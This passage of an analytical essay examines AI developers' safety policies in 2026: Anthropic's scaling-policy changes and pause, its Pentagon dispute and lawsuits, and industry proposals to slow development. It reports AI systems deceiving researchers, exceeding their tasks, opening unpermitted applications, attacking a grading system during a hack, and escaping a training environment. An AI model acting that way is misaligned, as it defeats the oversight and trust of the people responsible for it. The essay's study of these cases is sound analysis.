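Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it considered rivals' dangerous models and refused to treat them as an excuse. By 2026, competition was stronger and there was less hope of regulation. A company might reasonably start by cooperating and stop when too few others follow, much as students in the public goods experiments gave less when others did. But Anthropic made the change as its promise was becoming more expensive to keep, so it is hard to tell whether it had learned that too few others would cooperate or wanted to avoid the expense.

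### Conditional cooperation or the lowest standard

A clause that lets a company loosen its safety policy when rivals do not comply may be honest conditional cooperation, which makes sense in an assurance game, where each side does best by cooperating if the others do too. In that case, the company would loosen its rules only after a particular rival had done something dangerous, and would publish its evidence. It would tighten the rules again when rivals improved, and would support ways of checking every company, including itself. If the clause instead leads companies to sink to the lowest standard among them, they would loosen their rules based on predictions about rivals and move their safety thresholds as their own models got close to them. Each company would then cite the others' changes to justify its own.

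OpenAI's conditions fit the first description better on paper, and OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Even so, the requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival is weak. If three developers' safeguards scored 9, 6 and 2 out of 10, and the third made a dangerous release, the first could drop to 3 and still meet that requirement. Only the condition that overall risk not rise meaningfully could prevent this, and OpenAI judges for itself whether that condition is met.

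Anthropic's record is mixed. It removed its promise because of a situation it expected, before any rival had triggered the 2025 footnote, as the second reading predicts. Anthropic could answer that rewriting the rules during a crisis would have been worse. It also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. Under the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. It would not be enough for AI tools to keep progress steady while other sources of improvement ran out. Anthropic admits that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize", and a company looking for an escape could have used that difficulty to avoid ever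 reaching the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it was uncertain. Anthropic had also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on safety policy, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. These steps are hard to explain if the company only wanted fewer constraints, although admitting that it had met the threshold did not oblige it to stop.

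The rewrite may have done harm whatever Anthropic's motives were. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. He asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, weighs the honesty of admitting what one company can do alone against the risk that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Honesty has some value, since a promise that a company privately expects to abandon gives its rivals false assurance. But in February 2026 any conditional cooperators among its rivals learned that one of the developers most associated with caution no longer promised to stop alone.

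### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in *The New York Times*.

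OpenAI cancelled a model that people expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. There is no public figure for the loss, but OpenAI seems to have lost only some weeks of sales and kept its competitive position. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, so its customers already had new models. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

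The need to satisfy customers could explain the decision without any moral motive. A business that lets an AI agent into its email and files doesn't want one that lies about its work or opens applications it has no permission to use, so the safety failure was also a product fault. The risk of liability could also explain the decision. OpenAI's agents had already hacked another company that year, and releasing a model after OpenAI's own tests had recorded deception would have given evidence to any future plaintiff or regulator.

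Conscience may still have mattered, since somebody had to design tests that could embarrass the company and then insist that the company heed the results. The public evidence can't show how much each motive mattered, but concern about customers and liability is probably enough to explain what happened. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that behaved well for them but put mostly strangers at risk, for example by helping someone make a pathogen. The GPT-6.1 case shows that competition doesn't always push a company to release whatever it has built. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if caution conflicted with its business interests.

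### Anthropic's pause and the policies in December 2026

Anthropic provided a second example on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that how large the risk is depends on developers' choices, including whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

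Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This counts against the claim that a company cannot afford to pause alone, although one day's share price is weak evidence and investors may have expected the pause to be short. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had recently released a new model, so it still had something to sell. It also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, whose good opinion it had long sought, and their disapproval may have contributed to the decision to pause.

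Anthropic's written policy does not seem to have required the pause. Anthropic had met the policy's threshold for automated research, so it would have to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that all its leading competitors had the dangers under control. There is little sign of either. Anthropic instead used its freedom to pause in other circumstances, which the policy has spelled out since April. The pause is also narrower than its 2023 promise, which covered training as well as release.

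Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as its current policy on 2 December. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks and has published a separate document to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. Anthropic intends to add a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Until then, Anthropic could end its pause without breaking its policy if a rival released a stronger model, unless it had strong evidence that its leading competitors were all being careful.

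## Refusing military uses of AI: Google and Anthropic

In February 2026, the month it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, Anthropic refused to remove two limits on how the US Defense Department could use its models, even though the department was a customer that could punish it. Google had faced a similar but milder choice eight years earlier, when its employees objected to work it was doing for the department.

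### Google leaves Project Maven

The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google supplied some of the software. When its staff learned about this in early 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review, but the protesters feared it would help choose targets.

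In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. Days later, Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. These included technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help to do so, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The wording left room for argument, since a company could say that the main purpose of software for sorting video was not to injure anyone.

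The protest worked because Google needed AI researchers, who could easily find jobs elsewhere. The contract was also small. Google told employees it was worth $9 million, though internal emails that reporters obtained showed managers hoping for as much as $250 million a year. That October Google also withdrew from bidding for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some required certifications.

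Other contractors, mainly the data company Palantir, took over the work on Maven. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which by 2026 was helping the American military choose and rank targets in Iran, according to McNamee. Google's departure may have slowed the project for a while, but there is no sign that it made the military give up any planned use.

### The end of Google's principle

Google removed the list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025. In a company blog post, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supported national security, among other goals. Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international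 law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons or any other application in advance.

By then Google's rivals were already working with the military. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. Later that year Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began offering them its model Claude through Palantir. A conditional cooperator might well have abandoned its restraint. But Google also had commercial reasons to change its principles, and its staff had less influence than in 2018. It had fired dozens of employees in 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Five months after removing the list, Google won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

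### The demand and the refusal

Anthropic did not object to military work as such. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes close ties between the military and all four of those companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

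In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and called their concerns "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

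Anthropic's chief executive refused a day before the deadline. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values even where legal. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, was mainly practical. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence but current models were not reliable enough to control them. Better models could remove most of that objection, so only the limit on surveillance is a lasting moral position.

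Amodei also pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied that Claude was essential to it. He wrote that Anthropic would help the department switch if it preferred another supplier.

### The government's measures

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Scientific American reported that an official had told Axios before the deadline that the government would make Anthropic "pay a price".

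The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it restricted contractors' use of Claude only in work done directly under the department's contracts. The department had never before given an American company this label.

In this case a government punished a company for keeping its own rule, whereas most discussions of norms concern a community punishing someone who breaks a shared one.

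### OpenAI's agreement

On the day of the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's "red lines", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). That night he announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department.

OpenAI published parts of the contract. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added that nobody would intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its safety measures in place and involve staff with security clearances.

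These limits resemble Anthropic's, but the one on weapons depends on rules the government writes. Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so later policy changes could not loosen the limit. Even so, the contract mostly obliges the department to do what its own rules already required. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologized for the memo's tone.

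Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic by signing an open letter that asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. A group from both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement. Unlike the 2018 protest at Google, this one did not stop the work. OpenAI kept its contract, although the pressure probably helped bring about the added wording on surveillance.

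### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had used two different laws to exclude it.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's bans, and the label under a procurement law | The label under a 2018 supply chain security law |
| Ruling | 27 August: the measures illegally punished Anthropic for its speech | 25 September, by two votes to one: the label is lawful |
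| Result | Anthropic gets an injunction, but the department may choose another supplier | Claude stays out of the department's systems |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The department's four-page memo justifying the risk label emphasized the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to models once the department was running them. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

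The appeals judges treated the case as a dispute about a contract rather than speech. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential. They also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the best-known incident, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version made for national security agencies. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had stressed how unpredictable AI is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But unpredictability is a weak reason to exclude one company, because the government had conceded in San Francisco that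 Claude was inherently no riskier than any other model of this kind.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The label stands unless the court overturns the ruling.

### Whether the refusal prevented anything

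Replacing Claude took months. In mid-March, while American forces were using it in Iran, the department's chief AI officer said that even beginning the change would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department had to replace each use of Claude separately, and any new model needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. Anthropic kept supplying its models at nominal cost during the change.

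Emil Michael, the official in charge, told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. In early October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its original target. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, adds that the department had expanded its work with OpenAI, xAI and Google, which had left Maven in 2018.

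Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both he and Michael had reason to present the change as a success. But even if the new models were somewhat worse, the department could carry on without Anthropic. For ordinary military work, Anthropic's refusal moved business to other suppliers, much as Google's had.

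The refusal's effect on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons is harder to judge. The department said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose and wanted only to keep every lawful option open. There is no public evidence that it had used Claude for either purpose, or that it has since used another company's model to do so. Outsiders would be unlikely to know, because much of the work is classified.

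Anthropic might not have known of a breach either, because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do. It also had no technical means of enforcing its terms. If the department had accepted the two limits, the contract would have given Anthropic grounds to sue or to stop supplying new models after a breach, but Anthropic would have depended on the department's honesty or an insider's report to learn of one.

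Anthropic's refusal probably did more to change the terms on which OpenAI agreed to work. Anthropic had made the issue public, so OpenAI had to explain to its staff and customers how its agreement dealt with surveillance and weapons. The department was also willing to write some limits into a contract hours after punishing Anthropic for insisting on its own. It may have objected less to limits than to a supplier defining them itself and arguing for them in public. However, OpenAI might have asked for similar wording anyway, and its agreement gave the department an important replacement just as Anthropic was holding out. A united refusal by the leading developers would have put much more pressure on the department.

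### What refusing cost and gained

Google could leave Maven without being punished, but Anthropic risked losing both a contract worth up to $200 million and its business with any company that feared for its own military contracts. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

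The company did not suffer losses on that scale, partly because Lin's court in San Francisco suspended the measures within a month. When the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, Lin answered that the company had prospered while her injunction was in force, so its success did not show that the measures were harmless.

Anthropic also gained public support. The day after the ban, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its refusal may also have helped the company keep and recruit researchers, though no public figures show this.

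A strong product also protected Anthropic. In April it announced Mythos, a model it offered for defending computer systems, and White House officials were soon discussing how the government could work with the company on it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Mythos. A weaker company would have had less to offer the government and less money for a long lawsuit.

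Anthropic's punishment may influence other suppliers more than its popularity does. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling left American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Even a company that shared Anthropic's objections could decide that quietly accepting the standard clause was safer.

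### Who should decide

The government argues that voters choose a president, who directs the armed forces within limits set by Congress and the courts, and that an unelected supplier that forbids lawful uses puts its own judgement in place of theirs. It also argues that a commander should not have to wait for a company's answer during an attack. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department could telephone the company to request an exception to one of the limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, stresses the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential technology keeps control over lawful military uses. The appeals court took a similar view, holding that the president and the defence secretary must decide "how best to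 balance the competing risks".

Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions, and says it never objected to a particular operation. It argues that its limits concern broad types of use, and that a manufacturer knows where its product is unreliable. It also argues that "lawful" is too weak a standard for surveillance, because Congress wrote the laws before AI could search and combine so much personal data.

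The government's argument is convincing on the narrow point that a supplier should not be able to interrupt an operation. But Anthropic had no technical means to do so, and refusing to sell something for a stated purpose does not give a company command of the military. Nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier. Amodei acknowledged it before the deadline, Lin confirmed it, and even Thayer writes that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". The argument about elected authority is therefore a much better justification for replacing Anthropic than for telling every military contractor to stop dealing with it.

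The argument that elected authorities should set the limits also counts against relying on suppliers to protect the public. Anthropic's terms covered only its own models, and a later chief executive could drop them, as Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Congress could set limits for every supplier at once, for example by requiring the government to get a warrant before it buys records of Americans' movements.

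## Proposals by AI companies in late 2026 to slow down together

Anthropic had refused the Defense Department's terms on its own. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow development, which depended on his competitors also showing restraint.

His appeal came shortly after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that congressional elections were less than two months away and legislators were begging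 the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

### The endorsements of 12 September

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on a Saturday. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, disagreed.

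Most of these statements contained no commitments. Altman went furthest, promising that OpenAI would copy Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators in, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The endorsements gave each leader good evidence that the others thought the industry ought to slow down, a belief Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, but much weaker evidence that any of the others would slow down.

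### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for wanting a slowdown. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The hack of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them, also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

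Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could now put the time to use. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies keep training models but take long enough to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

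His plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier developer would give a team from an outside organization, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, including offices, badges and company laptops. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. This is the only step Anthropic committed itself to. It did so immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other developers. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company planned to use evaluators from several organizations and to show them what its own risk assessment teams see.

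The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast AI may improve unchecked. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The third step is agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. He thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

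Amodei compares such a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison is weakest on verification. Each side could count the other's missile silos in satellite images, but an image of a data centre does not show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers.

In September, then, Anthropic promised to let outsiders check whether it kept its promises, but it had not yet promised to slow down.

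### The lead over China

Amodei also argues that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead over Chinese developers, Chinese projects that have accepted no restraint will pull ahead and endanger national security. In November he said that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He wants an extra year or two, but by his figures, American companies acting without China could gain one year at most, and only by giving up their whole lead.

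To gain more time, the companies would need China to slow down too, or something to hold it back. Amodei has therefore also called for tighter controls on exports to China, which can slow a developer even if it hasn't promised to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on chips that he supports.

Under this limit, some companies can give up less time than others. Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and a second American company is three months behind the leader. The second company can give up only six months. A company level with the Chinese developer can give up nothing. By the same reasoning, Chinese developers should never slow down first, since they have no lead to give up. A slowdown under this rule has to start with the leader, and it ends when the lead runs out unless the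 others have joined by then.

Amodei's rule assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace while the Americans slowed. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, a slowdown in the United States would also slow them, and the lead would last longer than he fears. His rule also treats falling behind as worse than the danger of continuing to race. In the race model, holding back alone became worthwhile once a disaster was bad enough for everyone and each reckless project added to the danger. Someone who thinks both conditions hold for AI has less reason to speed up again when the lead is gone.

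### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel proposing five duties that a federal law would impose on companies at or near the frontier. He also described what Anthropic was doing without such a law.

| Duty proposed for the law | Nearest step Anthropic has taken |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Publishes a risk report every three to six months |
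| Let the government or licensed outsiders test models and block their training or release | Has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
| Admit evaluators with employee-like access | Has begun working with them |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
| Stop at capability thresholds until safety has improved to match | Has put off training its next model by at least six weeks |

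Most of Anthropic's own steps are weaker than the duties it wants the law to impose. Parekh reports that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. During its 14-day wait, Anthropic may use a new model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make later models more capable. If each generation of models took four months to build, this wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, while the proposed legal wait would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. Both effects would be smaller in practice because staff and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait.

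The delay in training is a larger concession. Anthropic moved pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead over China, or an eighth of a twelve-month lead.

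Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than a hundred others, including several of its most senior capability leads. This gives competitors better evidence of restraint than an essay does, because it takes skilled labour away from the race and the company can't reverse it quickly without disruption.

### A yardstick for shared limits

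OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

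Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had suggested how to measure progress towards a limit, and a limit cannot be set without a measure.

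The measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual next tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over those tokens, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

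On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast that models will gain further "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of their perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki expects the main current methods of auditing a model's alignment to become less reliable at the same time. He proposes that developers stay above a common perplexity limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

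*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate. But he named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

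In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. He compared the scores of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores did overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). He is not sure the same holds for the leading private models, but if it does, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a cap. It could take less, because companies would shift their effort to whatever the cap did not cover.

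Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/64. If one model reads the word as two tokens with a probability of 1/8 each, its perplexity is 8. If the other reads it as three tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4. The second model seems closer to the limit even though it predicts the word no better. Companies could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would have to keep that text out of their training data, and someone would have to check that they did.

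Anthropic has suggested three other measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These are more closely related to the danger that worries Amodei, but harder for outsiders to verify. For example, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August.

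### Why a conditional promise needs a measure

A developer that promises to stay within a limit whatever others do needs to know only its own score, but if its promise depends on rivals staying within the limit too, the developer also has to know their scores and believe those scores are accurate.

The race model can show how good a measure has to be. In the worked example with a disaster risk of 0.8, a developer did better by being careful only if it put the chance that its rival was careful above 2/3. Suppose a developer first puts that chance at 1/2, and its rival then reports a score within the limit. An honest rival always reports such a score, and a cheat does so with probability *g*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is careful rises to 1/(1 + *g*), which is above 2/3 only if *g* is below 1/2.

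If cheats can always game the measure, *g* is 1 and confidence stays at a half, so the developer races. If they succeed a quarter of the time, confidence rises to 0.8 and the developer holds back. The measure doesn't have to be perfect, but cheats have to fail more than half the time for the developer to hold back. Kaplan's objection that loss is easy to game is therefore important. A misleading measure can also destroy trust when nobody is cheating, as it would if rivals mistook Anthropic's lower perplexity for a breach.

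The leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay agreed to go slower but did not say how slow. Without an agreed limit, even an honest developer cannot tell whether it is cooperating. It could believe it was keeping its word while its rivals believed it was racing.

### What the companies did next

On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was either an election-season trick or another bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written to suit itself. One answer, found in Amodei's essay, is that a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But Sacks had a point, because each company could in theory slow development of its own models at any time.

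Some companies did slow down. OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its training environment. It also shelved a model that month. Anthropic followed with a delay in November.

The companies also kept releasing models. OpenAI released at least three between Altman's endorsement and the end of November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Musk predicted in November that xAI's next big model, Grok 5, would surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK.

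Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gave it a record 174 on the index that Ivanov used, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The best score had previously risen by about 14 points a year, or a little over two points every two months. Since the leaders agreed that progress at the frontier should slow down, it had therefore been about twice as fast as the earlier trend.

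Developers had probably started building most of these models before September, and Amodei had said that pacing did not mean stopping. The releases broke no promise, because nobody had committed to a particular pace. But they show that the endorsements alone did little to slow the race in the first two months. The restraint came later, or after a problem inside a company.

It's also hard to say how much that restraint cost, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay.

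### Whether companies should police themselves

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes but objects to his plan. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, under threat of heavy fines. Unless the company's own funders matched staff pay, evaluators invited by a company would earn far less than the staff around them and would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would be more like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, which went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion. OpenAI had postponed its own, saying it had too much safety work to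 do.

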